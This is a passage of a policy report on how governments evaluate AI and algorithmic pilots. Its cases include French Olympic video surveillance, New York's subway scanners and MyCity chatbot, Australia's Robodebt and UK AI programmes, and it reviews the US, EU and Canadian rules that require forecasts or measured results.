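An independent chair led the evaluation committee, which included members of parliament, specialists and representatives of the services that used the software. The committee settled its indicators, which included false alerts, the number of interventions and public perception, on 25 July 2024, the day before the Olympics opened in Paris (Comité d'évaluation, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images*, 2025). It considered whether to abandon the system, extend it or make it permanent to be a political choice outside its remit.

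The results differed greatly by type of detection. RATP, in the table, runs the Paris metro.

| What the software looked for | User and period | Alerts | False alerts | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to a forbidden area | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 324 | 21% |
| Entry to a forbidden area | SNCF, six events | 893 | 233 | 26% |
| Crowd density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 | 12% |
| Crowd density | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 | 10% |
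| Movement in the wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 | 0% |
| Abandoned objects | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 151 | 78% |
| Abandoned objects | SNCF, six events | 629 | 423 | 67% |
| Outbreak of fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 3 | 43% |

The software flagged benches, puddles and seated people as abandoned luggage, and confused fires with car headlights and illuminated signs. The Paris police dropped detection of fallen people before the operational phase because it worked so badly in early tests. Only Cannes tried firearm detection, which produced false alarms when people stretched out an arm or scratched their noses, but it improved at later events.

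Even correct alerts could be useless. During the Olympics, SNCF received 102 correct alerts about abandoned objects, but 81 of them were for cleaning equipment. RATP's staff passed only 14 of 1,569 correct alerts to their command centre. SNCF intervened three times in response to 989 alerts. At the Cannes film festival, operators managed to process 25,639 of the software's 37,194 alarms, and none required anyone to go to the scene.

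These figures do not show how much the software missed. Measuring that would have required someone to watch the same footage or stage incidents, such as leaving a bag on a platform. The committee asked for such checks, but only some users did them, and only occasionally. The Paris police compiled no statistics during the Olympics. Users also set high thresholds to avoid getting too many alerts. RATP received no alerts about crowd movements during the Games because it had set the detection speed so high, so the lack of alerts does not indicate how accurate the software was.

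The Olympics were also a poor setting for the test because so many police officers, soldiers and volunteers were present that somebody would usually notice a problem anyway. The software was more useful where staff were scarce, such as on a large, uninhabited island near the rowing venue at Vaires-sur-Marne. RATP halved its response time after an alert, and most transport staff wanted to keep the system. The committee judged its operational value limited but real.

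On 25 September 2024, about four months before these findings were published, the Paris police prefect told a National Assembly committee that he strongly favoured an extension. The Senate later concluded that the results were too limited to justify making the system permanent or abandoning it, and saw several reasons for an extension. In a report, the National Assembly likewise called any judgement premature.

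Parliament voted to extend the experiment to 2027 in a law on transport security, but in April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck out the extension as unrelated to the original bill. The experiment was included again in the bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, and an Assemblée nationale paper on that bill discusses its use at those Games.

A longer test is reasonable after inconclusive results, especially since the software seemed to become more useful as staff gained experience. But it is hard to see which findings would have led parliament to stop. A second round will be no more conclusive unless the users measure missed incidents and parliament decides beforehand how many useful interventions would justify the cost.

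### New York's subway weapons scanners

In March 2024 New York's mayor, Eric Adams, announced that the city would try out gun-detecting scanners in the subway. He said the police would use the trial to "further evaluate the equipment's effectiveness" (Fortune, 2024). The scanner on display came from Evolv, which critics had accused of doctoring software test results.

The pilot began on 27 July 2024 and lasted 30 days, according to City Limits. In late August, Adams called it "very impressive", ArcaMax reported, but the police had not yet published any figures. They did so in October, about two months after the pilot ended. City & State (2024) was among the first to report them:

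- The police made 2,749 scans at 20 stations.
- The scanners raised 118 false alarms, or 4.29% of scans.
- Police found 12 knives and no guns.

The police divided the number of false alarms by the number of scans, which makes the scanners look more precise than they were. If all 12 knives set off an alarm, there were 130 alarms and 91% of them were false.

The pilot found no guns in 2,749 scans, but that was too few scans to measure how well the scanners detect guns in the subway. If one passenger in 10,000 carried a gun, even a perfect scanner would find none in that many scans about three times out of four. The police could have tested detection by having officers carry unloaded weapons through the scanners, and used the stations to study delays, refusals and staffing.

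According to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*, the police's public statement was four sentences long and did not mention how long each scan took, how many officers the scanners needed or how many riders refused. Adams had predicted at the launch that every turnstile would eventually be able to detect guns, CBS News reported. But in October the police said they were still evaluating the pilot and had signed no contract with Evolv. They did not say what result would lead them to buy the scanners, so it is unclear whether the poor figures were why they had not done so.

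### New York's business chatbot

The same administration launched the MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. Allen's *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws* describes it as a pilot advertised as providing "actionable and trusted information". Unlike most pilots, it was open to everyone from the start. The city later gave auditors a one-page summary of a 2023 test, but the summary was too brief to show whether testers had looked for wrong or inconsistent answers.

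Journalists at The Markup and THE CITY tested New York City's AI chatbot in early 2024. It told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips, landlords they could reject tenants with housing vouchers, and shops they could refuse cash, all of which would have been illegal. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the city kept the chatbot online but warned users not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. Mayor Eric Adams argued that it needed real-world use to improve.

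That argument would be stronger for a tool that only trained staff could use, since they might catch its mistakes. Shop owners ask about the law because they do not know it. The disclaimer also undermined the chatbot's original purpose of providing information people could trust.

In March 2025, about a year after the journalists' tests, the city expanded the chatbot to cover government services in general, while it was still officially in beta testing. The New York City Comptroller, the city's chief auditor, examined it as part of a wider review, *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*, published on 30 December 2025. The auditors got different answers when they asked the same question twice, and writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the result.

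The two sides also disagreed about how to calculate success. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions, but only 70 rated the answers, and 50 of those ratings were negative.

50 / 70 = 71% negative

50 / 2,200 = 2.3% negative

The technology office preferred the second calculation, which treats everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. The first, which counts only people who gave a rating, isn't a reliable estimate for all users either, because annoyed people may be more likely to leave one. The office and the New York City Comptroller also disagreed about how to calculate accuracy. The office claimed more than 95%, but it left some questions out of the denominator. The Comptroller included them and calculated between 84.8% and 92.7% for August. Having experts check a random sample of answers would have been more informative than any of these figures.

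The office rejected the auditors' recommendation for structured tests of the chatbot's flaws, saying it already ran them. It had no plans to take the chatbot out of beta testing.

A change of mayor ended the pilot. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, named the chatbot as a possible saving to help close the city's $12 billion budget gap. He called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of his transition team had read the journalists' work and suggested the cut. The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February, about 22 months after learning of the errors. The evidence influenced the decision only after the officials who had defended the chatbot had left.

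### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt is the clearest example of a government expanding an automated tool that did not work, although it used a fixed calculation and no machine learning. It compared welfare recipients' declared income with annual figures from the tax office to find overpayments. Its central error was income averaging, which spread a person's yearly earnings evenly over 26 fortnights.

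Suppose that someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging gives

A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 per fortnight

The person earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months and then nothing. But the calculation made it look as if they had hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, creating a false debt. Before the scheme, compliance officers used such discrepancies only as a reason to look more closely. They reviewed about 20,000 cases a year and asked employers for details where necessary.

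Officials had warnings about robodebt before the government approved it. Macdonald (2023) reports in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that in 2014 Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the Department of Human Services, expressed reservations about the proposal going ahead without testing. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services also advised that year that the method did not fit social security law.

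Services Australia, the agency that now administers benefits, records that the pilot started in early 2015. The government committed itself to the scheme in that year's budget, while the pilot was only beginning. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the government expanded the scheme in later budgets and that averaging, as officials used it, did not produce accurate results.

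Most of the harm came late in the scheme. In its response to the inquiry, the Australian Government states that the scheme targeted most people after early 2017, and cites 681,292 reviews under the version that began then. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, was investigating the scheme around early 2017, but it continued until late 2019. Australia's anti-corruption commission examined his investigation, among other events, for possible serious misconduct by officials (NACC, 2026).

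A pilot judged by the money it recovered would have looked like a success, because averaging income produces debts whether or not people owe them. Officials could have discovered this without a large trial by comparing averaged income with actual income for each fortnight in a few hundred past cases with payslips.

### Britain's AI Exemplars

Britain's AI Exemplars programme consisted of pilots in different departments, with central support for evaluation and other shared needs. Government Digital Service (GDS) officials had set out the approach in August 2025 as a way to test ideas quickly and learn from them. Ten months later, GDS's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026) listed "difficulties evidencing value early on", procurement rules and poor data among the barriers that teams often met. Departments had also duplicated one another's work.

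The government responded by moving to fewer, larger programmes. One is a national AI tutoring programme for schools, and the review describes the exemplars as stepping stones to it. Another is new investment in AI that helps the National Health Service analyse scans.

The review gives some reasons for this change but little evidence about individual tools. It mentions two counts of use, more than 150,000 meetings summarised in the probation service and millions of scans supported by a diagnostics fund. It also credits the fund with shorter turnaround times but gives no figure, and it cites no evaluation of any single exemplar. Readers therefore cannot tell which pilots succeeded or what the government learned from them about tutoring.

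Fewer programmes could still lead to better evidence. Ten departments each running a small pilot may lack the staff and users for a proper trial, whereas a national tutoring programme could introduce the software in randomly chosen schools first and compare their test scores with those of other schools. But a large programme may have a budget, a public launch and ministers' support before anyone knows whether it works. If a small pilot produced little clear evidence of its value, making it national does not solve that problem unless the evaluation also improves.

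### When results changed the decision

| Case | Main measures | Results ready | Results public | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | Bias, and performance against caseworkers | Late 2023 | June 2025 | Stopped in November 2023 |
| French video surveillance | False alerts, interventions, public perception | January 2025 | Early 2025 | Extension voted, struck out in April 2025, then proposed again |
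| Subway scanners | Weapons found, false alarms | After late August 2024 | October 2024 | No contract by October 2024 |
| MyCity chatbot | Accuracy, user ratings | Early 2024, from journalists | Early 2024 | Expanded in March 2025, closed by February 2026 |
| Robodebt | Overpayments recovered | No test before the proposal | July 2023, from the inquiry | Approved in 2015, expanded in later budgets |
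| AI Exemplars | Counts of use | By June 2026 | June 2026 | Fewer, larger programmes, by June 2026 |

Stopping was relatively easy for Amsterdam because it had chosen its criteria before the live pilot, run the tool for only a few months and not yet built the rest of its welfare system around it. The Netherlands had also just been through a scandal in which the tax authorities falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud, so continuing with a possibly biased algorithm would have been very damaging politically. It is hard to know how much each of these factors mattered, and a city with the same results but no recent scandal might have given the project manager his extra year.

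Governments in New York and Australia, by contrast, expanded their tools despite clear evidence of errors. Anyone could see the chatbot's mistakes by comparing its answers with the law, so more research would hardly have helped. The governments lacked an official with both the authority to stop the tool and a reason to do so.

No government is known to have set a numerical threshold for success in any of the six cases. Without one, the same results can support opposite decisions. French legislators treated a handful of interventions as a reason for more testing, but opponents could have cited the same number as a reason to stop. Britain's breast screening trial shows that setting a threshold is possible.

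Results were often published too late to affect the decision. Amsterdam's council members had to debate the end of Smart Check without the detailed results that journalists later obtained. Early publication gives outsiders the chance to object before a government commits more money, although it does not guarantee a better outcome, as the chatbot case shows.

These six cases are well documented because they drew unusual scrutiny. Robodebt harmed so many people that it led to a public inquiry. The French system was controversial enough for parliament to demand an evaluation, and New York has local journalists who test city software. Tools that work without trouble, or are quietly dropped, seldom get this attention, so the sample probably exaggerates how often pilots fail spectacularly.

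It may also exaggerate how carefully governments test their tools. Amsterdam handed over its code and data when journalists asked, and Lighthouse Reports contrasts this openness with the response of other governments it investigated. Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its own model for bias.

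The six cases can show how a decision goes right or wrong, but not how often. To estimate that, researchers would need to draw pilots at random from a complete list, including those that ended. The 141 discontinued AI systems that the Netherlands Court of Audit counted would be a good place to start.

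## Why evaluation is skipped and which rules require it

Officials rarely record why they did not evaluate a pilot, so the evidence about causes comes mostly from small interview studies and documents. This evidence is fairly good on missing data, scarce skills and dependence on suppliers, but limited on budgets and politics. Several governments have rules that could force departments to evaluate AI, but most of these rules require departments to forecast a tool's effects, and few require them to measure its benefits.

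### No baseline and no agreed measure

For *Fault Lines* (2026), Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and third-sector professionals between June and August 2025 about AI in British councils. Their case study was support for children with special educational needs. Participants had no shared language for baselines, counterfactuals, error rates or rework, and said these rarely came up in council discussions. Councils also paid little attention to complaints and appeals when they judged a tool. The researchers found participants through their own networks and by recommendation, so the interviews show what kinds of problem exist but not how common they are.

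One participant said that "return on investment is really hard to prove", although councils have to justify their spending. Lyu and colleagues conclude that councils buy AI tools because they are anxious to keep pace, without clearly assessing the evidence.

Central government had similar problems. *Whitehall and AI*, by Aiyar-Majeed and Gill, describes two private roundtables that the Institute for Government, a think tank, held with the software consultancy Scott Logic in 2024. The paper reports that there were plenty of pilots but no consistent measure for deciding which tools to extend, and that it was unclear who would evaluate the pilots or make that decision. The short account does not show how many participants held each view. But the National Audit Office reported the same year that the government's draft AI strategy had no performance metrics, which supports the paper's conclusion.

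A missing baseline is often easier to repair than officials suggest. Suppose a council gives its social workers a drafting assistant in January and decides only in June to measure the results. Nobody recorded how long reports took the previous year, and the council cannot recover that, but it still has the old reports. An experienced social worker could score 100 of them alongside 100 new ones, without knowing which were drafted with the assistant. This would not fully separate the tool's effect from other changes, but it would reveal a serious fall in quality.

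### Suppliers' claims and the staff to check them

Many departments rely on suppliers for information about performance. In the United States, more than 300 public bodies use the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions for suppliers. The GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments, designed the form to help its members judge products before buying them. Suppliers have to explain how they measure performance and give their current results.

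*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on 39 completed forms and interviews with nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies. Suppliers described the purpose of their tools well, and 16 forms received the top score for this. But 21 forms contained no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as the error rate in transcribed words, without giving a number. Other suppliers gave a number without describing the test, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None had used a publicly available dataset, so buyers could not compare products.

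The form's design partly explains these gaps. The coalition publishes the forms in a searchable registry, so they also serve as advertising, and suppliers told the researchers they worried about revealing sensitive information to competitors. The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete. Some suppliers may have had results they would share privately, and several interviewees said that exchanges became franker once the two sides trusted each other. Some of the 21 tools may therefore have been tested, but buyers who read the forms had no results to use.

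A finance specialist at a small city told the researchers that the technical details did not matter, and asked, "how does it solve the problem?" The question is sensible, but a supplier cannot answer it for a city that has not yet used the tool. One supplier reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". Even if this is accurate, it may depend on how long reports took before and how carefully staff checked the drafts, so the buyer has to run its own pilot to find out how much time the tool would save.

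Few public bodies have the staff to evaluate pilots well. A participant in Lyu and colleagues' study cited a 2025 government review, which found that 2% of local public-sector staff had a background in digital data or technology, compared with 6% across the whole public sector. A council without analysts will struggle to challenge a supplier's figures or design a comparison. It could still hire a university team or share one with other councils, and a participant who worked on joint projects said that councils with university partners were making faster progress.

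### Short budgets and early announcements

The evidence that short budgets prevent evaluation is mostly indirect. In *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026), Legara, Jose and Martinez, who all work at the Philippine education department's AI research centre, examined two AI projects in a large public school system. One tool estimates young pupils' body measurements from photographs so that schools can refer some of the children for help. The other looks for early signs of learning difficulties in recordings of children reading aloud.

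Developers built an early version of the photograph tool within two months. They then took more than six months to collect data from more schools, because they had to negotiate approval and access at many sites. The photograph tool and the reading tool both remained in validation or limited pilots. For the reading tool, internal reviewers wanted a comparison with existing screening methods, limits on who could see a child's score, and a clear route for referring children to qualified staff.

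Legara and colleagues list five conditions for wider use: funding beyond the pilot, workable procedures, data, human oversight and legal clarity. Their example of a funding gap is a tool that works in a pilot but that nobody can pay to maintain or retrain afterwards. They do not report that this happened to either project, so their study is better evidence about approvals and data than about budgets. It also shows that the same shortages can block both use and evaluation. If a school has nobody to help the children a tool identifies, those children's reading will not improve, however accurate the tool is.

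Political pressure is also hard to prove. Britain's 2025 AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Lyu and colleagues discuss, urges public bodies to "rapidly pilot and scale AI products and services". It also tells them to extend only the successful pilots, which requires some measure of success. In two cases described earlier, governments committed money before the full results existed. HMRC secured funding for its travel-data checks on the basis of interim findings, and Australia approved robodebt while its pilot was only beginning.

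These cases show the order of events, but not that an announcement caused anyone to drop an evaluation. The incentive to drop one is clear enough, though, because once a minister has promised a national rollout, good results change nothing and bad results embarrass the minister and the officials who paid for the study.

### Lessons that nobody wrote down

Even when officials learn something from an AI project, they may not pass it on. In April 2026, GAO published a review of 13 AI purchases at four US agencies: the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials responsible. They chose the purchases for variety, so the review does not show how common its findings are across federal AI.

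None of the four agencies required staff to systematically collect lessons from AI purchases. In January 2023, for example, Veterans Affairs retired SoKAT, a tool that supported suicide prevention, because it did not improve on existing methods enough to justify its cost. This was a sound reason to stop, and it suggests that officials had made some comparison with those methods. But they documented no lessons, even though lessons could have helped the department's several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention.

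The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a tool that finds disaster damage in aerial and satellite images. Staff noticed that the model was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training data. They told the supplier but did not record the problem for colleagues. The agency later kept the supplier for another 12 months, so a team in another part of the country could use the tool without knowing about this weakness.

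Purchasing rules can also rule out evaluation from the start. FEMA used an existing contract for a separate planning tool because a new contract would have taken too long, but the existing one did not let it require the supplier to test new features after the purchase. Officials on Maven, a military programme that analyses images, said the Defense Department had first funded it without well-defined requirements in order to move fast. They could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables and later began adding performance measures to new contracts.

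GAO recommended that all four agencies require staff to collect lessons and submit them to a shared repository, and the agencies agreed. The lessons would help the next buyer, but their value depends on the evidence behind them, and the recommendation does not require anyone to run an evaluation.

### Rules that require forecasts and rules that require results

A forecast and a measurement can both appear under the heading of "assessment", so the table separates them for four sets of rules.

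| Rules | Forecast before use | Measurement | Does wider use depend on a measured benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Impact assessment for high-impact uses | Tests before deployment, monitoring afterwards | No |
| US Medicare innovation law | Expected effect on cost and quality | Evaluation of spending and quality of care | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Assessment of effects on fundamental rights | Real-world tests, monitoring of the system | No |
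| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Bias tests, monitoring, information on effectiveness | No |

France's time-limited law on video surveillance required measured results too, but it left parliament free to extend the trial whatever they showed.

### Memorandum M-25-21 in the United States

The Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It applies to most federal agencies and gave them a year to adopt minimum safeguards for high-impact AI. An agency has to take these steps:

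1. It decides whether the tool is high-impact. The memorandum presumes that some uses qualify, such as deciding on benefits or predicting crime. An official who disagrees must explain why in writing.
2. It tests the tool before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes.
3. It completes an impact assessment covering the expected benefits, the data, the costs and the possible harm. Someone in the agency who did not help to develop the tool reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.
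4. It monitors the deployed tool for problems, trains the staff who use it and offers people a human review or an appeal where appropriate.
5. It stops using the tool if it cannot meet the requirements.

The impact assessment has to compare the tool with the agency's existing process, which many forecasts don't do. But it concerns the *expected* benefit, which the agency can support with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", so a well-argued paragraph could be enough. An agency without access to the software can send test data to the supplier and receive the results, which leaves the supplier in control of the test.

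One provision comes close to requiring outcome evaluation. It requires each agency's chief AI officer to set up ways to measure and evaluate the "ongoing performance and effectiveness" of high-impact tools, but the memorandum specifies no baseline, comparison group or publication date.

Agencies have three ways to avoid the safeguards. One is to conclude that a tool is not high-impact, as the Department of Energy did in April 2026 when it reclassified two Copilot products at a national laboratory, according to FedScoop. Another is to get a waiver from the chief AI officer, who must renew it every year, report it to the White House budget office within 30 days and publish a summary. Agencies rarely use waivers, perhaps because the other routes involve less paperwork.

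The third route is the exemption for pilots. The chief AI officer must certify the pilot and keep a central record of it, and people should be able to opt in or out where possible. The pilot must also be "of limited scale and duration", but the memorandum sets no maximum for either. An exemption makes sense for a short test, since an agency cannot describe a tool's real-world performance before trying it. But the agency does not have to report what the pilot achieved, even if it wants to deploy the tool fully and must therefore complete the tests and the assessment.

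### Medicare's innovation law and the WISeR model

American law is much stricter about experiments in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older and some disabled people. A law of 2010 created an innovation centre within the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) to test new ways of paying for and delivering care, which it calls models. The Social Security Administration (SSA) publishes the text, and SSA's *Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation* sets out the conditions. The government must evaluate every model's effects on spending and on quality of care, including results for patients, and make the findings public. It can then expand a model, even nationwide, if three conditions hold:

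- It expects the expansion to cut spending without reducing quality, or to improve quality without raising spending.
- The chief actuary of CMS certifies that net spending would not rise.
- The expansion would not deny or limit patients' coverage or benefits.

The actuary's role matters because someone other than the model's managers has to judge whether it is likely to save money. According to GAO's *CMS Innovation Center* (2026), the actuary's office certifies a model if it estimates a 90% to 95% likelihood of savings. By January 2025 the centre had tested 70 models and expanded four nationwide. Another 24 were still running, so the share could rise, but pilots do not automatically lead to national use.

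Since 1 January 2026, this law has governed an experiment with AI called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. It requires patients in six states to get advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, such as steroid injections in the spine. Private companies review the requests and may use AI (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). A human clinician must review every refusal.

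CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* lists "comparison feasibility" among the reasons for choosing the states, so evaluators should be able to compare patients with similar ones elsewhere. The Federal Register notice (2025) cites the evaluation of an earlier CMS model that required approval for repeated ambulance trips, and suggests that deaths did not rise although Medicare refused some requests. That is encouraging, but refusing an operation carries different risks from refusing an ambulance trip.

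Independent evaluation is especially important because CMS pays the companies for requests they refuse, provided the service does not meet Medicare's criteria and nobody overturns the refusal on resubmission or appeal. A refusal therefore counts as a saving when the patient gives up without appealing, whether or not they needed the treatment. If CMS judged the model only by money saved, stricter companies would look more successful, much as robodebt looked successful when officials counted the debts it raised. The law prevents this by also requiring evidence on quality.

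Early reports of delays show why patient outcomes need measuring. In February 2026 CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, when the limit was three days. Sixteen hospitals in Washington State told their association that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks.

Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, concludes from about 1,000 pages of government records that WISeR led to widespread delays and denials of care. Cohen writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group that sued to obtain the records. Hanson notes that a later batch of letters between CMS and the companies does not establish whether patients lost treatment they needed. Comparing these patients' health with that of patients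 in other states could help settle the question.

The law still allows considerable delay. It sets no maximum size or length for a test, and courts cannot review either. WISeR can run until the end of 2031, and CMS has said it may add regions, companies and services before then. The law requires publication "in a timely fashion" but gives no deadline. CMS can also adopt parts of a model without expanding the whole, and GAO reports that CMS has done so with earlier models.

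Congress could also end WISeR before anyone knows the results. A House committee approved a ban on its funding in June 2026, although the Senate voted in July against taking up a repeal. The temporary law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December. Stopping a harmful programme early can be right, but lawmakers would be basing this decision on letters, complaints and a survey of 16 hospitals.

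### The EU AI Act

The main duties in the EU AI Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems, including tools that help to decide who receives public benefits. Article 60 sets rules for testing such systems on real cases before they meet the Act's full requirements. The developer needs a plan with objectives and methods, approval from the national regulator and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people involved. It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more, and the developer must report the final outcomes to the regulator.

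These provisions produce measured results to check whether a system complies with the Act, but they don't require a comparison with the old way of working. A department can also avoid them by waiting until the supplier has certified the system and then running its pilot as ordinary use.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must cover who may be affected, what harm could follow, how humans will oversee the system and what the body will do if something goes wrong. A body can reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the supplier. Nobody has to check later whether the assessment's predictions were correct. Other articles require monitoring after deployment, mainly to find risks and malfunctions.

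A system can fall outside the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not profile people. For example, a supplier might argue that software that sorts incoming applications only prepares a decision. That argument would be weaker if the order in which officials saw the applications affected who was paid.

The provisions on real-world testing have applied since 2 August 2026. The rights assessment was due to start the same day, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027. Under the original text, older systems in public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. Many European departments can therefore introduce AI tools for several years without even a rights assessment.

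### Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making

Canada's directive, in effect since 2019, requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. They must also test data and models for bias before launch, monitor outcomes on a schedule and give people a way to challenge decisions. Closer to outcome evaluation is the requirement to publish information on how effectively and efficiently their systems meet programme objectives.

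Unlike the American memorandum, the directive does not generally exempt pilots with real clients. A department can stay outside the rules by testing on sample data, which is reasonable, or by not using the tool in decisions about clients.

The directive's requirement for information on effectiveness is weak because it prescribes no baseline, comparison group or deadline. A department could meet it by reporting that a system processed 10,000 applications in half the usual time, without examining whether the decisions were right. Expansion does not depend on the results either. In the OECD's survey, Canada reported no impact studies, although the directive had been in force for about five years. Officials may have overlooked some studies, but the clause does not appear to have made evaluation routine.

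### When a full evaluation costs more than it teaches

There is a serious argument against requiring an impact evaluation for every pilot. An evaluation is worth its price only if the results might change a decision and the better decision saves enough. As a rough guide, a department should pay for one if

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the results change the decision, *L* is the loss this would avoid, and *C* is the cost of the evaluation, including any benefit lost while waiting.

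Suppose a council wants 50 licences for a writing assistant at £200 each per year for two years. If the tool is useless, the council wastes £20,000. If there is a 30% chance that an evaluation would reveal this, the council should pay no more than £6,000 for the evaluation, which rules out a large trial. For 20,000 licences at £400 each per year over the same period, the potential waste is £16 million, and the same reasoning justifies spending up to £4.8 million on evaluation.

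Medicare shows that strict testing can be slow and expensive. Its innovation centre typically needs 18 to 36 months to prepare a model, and it committed $11.4 billion between 2011 and 2024, though much of that paid for the models themselves. The actuary's standard may also exclude models that are worth trying. A model with an 80% chance of saving $1 billion and a 20% chance of losing $500 million has an expected gain of $700 million, but it would fail the standard because the savings are less than 90% certain. Such a strict standard is easier to defend for a national change to patients' care than for office software.

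Delay also carries risks. Lyu and colleagues heard that council staff were secretly pasting sensitive case notes into ChatGPT, and that slow approval of safe alternatives encouraged this. Two participants called inertia or inaction the biggest risk. Both were consultants, and one had designed an AI drafting tool, so they had an interest in faster adoption. But their concern is plausible, since Ontario's public servants also used generative AI mostly on unapproved sites.

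Evaluation is seldom the main cause of delay. Officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that a contract could take two years to award, and blamed market research and an approval process that can take up to a year. In the Philippine schools, approvals and access to data held up the work. Skipping the evaluation would have saved little time in either case. A staggered rollout need not cause much delay, because some offices usually have to wait for a new tool anyway.

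Tools don't need a full evaluation if they are cheap, easy to cancel, and make only mistakes that the user can see and correct. A program that suggests headlines for a staff newsletter meets all these conditions, so a short user survey and a check of a few dozen outputs would be enough. Aiyar-Majeed and Gill favour quick experiments and tolerance of failure, but they still want a consistent measure of success for deciding which tools to keep.

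This argument does not hold for a tool that can stop a benefit or refuse an operation, even if the software costs almost nothing, because *L* then includes the harm to people who had no say in the purchase. The argument is also weaker when many departments run small pilots. A hundred departments that each buy 50 licences spend £2 million in total over two years, and one shared trial could serve all of them.

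A department can also lose the ability to go back, as staff forget the old method or it cuts the posts that supported it. New York's business chatbot was easy to switch off, but the city left it running for about 22 months after journalists showed that it gave illegal advice. A department that relies on being able to cancel a tool should therefore write an end date into the contract, so that the tool stops unless an official gives a reason to renew it.

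## What the record implies for more capable AI systems

Most of the tools governments have evaluated draft text or score cases, and a person decides what happens next. In 2026 governments were also piloting AI agents and giving the newest commercial models to whole workforces. If departments evaluate these systems the same way as the earlier ones, with a user survey, a count of logins and a report published after the decision to scale, they will probably learn less and take longer to notice mistakes.

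### What governments are deploying

GOV.UK Chat, which answers the public's questions from guidance on the British government's website, has the best published evidence among the recent large rollouts. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) came out ten days before the tool became available in the GOV.UK app on 26 March. It covers two pilots, one with 10,136 people on the web and one with 641 app users. Experts and automated tools scored the answers, and accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90% in the latest.

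The evidence that the tool helped people is weaker. In the app pilot, 73% of surveyed users found it useful and 64% were satisfied, but these figures appear to come from only 45 responses. With so few, the true share who found it useful could be from about 59% to 84%, even if the respondents were typical. In the web pilot, 99 people each did five timed tasks, but the report gives no times for the same tasks using an ordinary search. The Government Digital Service (2025) had also announced the release in December, three months before it published the findings.

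The release itself was cautious. The team first made the tool available without publicity, and about 7,800 people had used it by mid-May, according to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) reports that 563,000 registered app users could opt in by then.

The next British step is an agent that acts for the user, for example by filling in forms and booking appointments. In August 2025, the UK government promised an evaluation before each stage and said a national rollout could follow from the end of 2027 (*AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*). The tender for the pilot, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), valued the contract at £0. An unpaid supplier has a reason to want the pilot to grow, so someone else should judge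 the results. The department chose Anthropic, whose models also power GOV.UK Chat.

A first pilot looked at how an assistant could help people aged 16 to 24 explore careers, but the UK government's online roadmap gives no results. The roadmap schedules "agentic answers" in GOV.UK Chat for March 2027. The Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026) announced new AI tools with much the same purpose in November.

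The largest rollout is GenAI.mil, the US Defense Department's platform for commercial AI models, which opened in December 2025. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million staff had used it by September, about 500,000 of them nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher figure, so even the number of users is uncertain.

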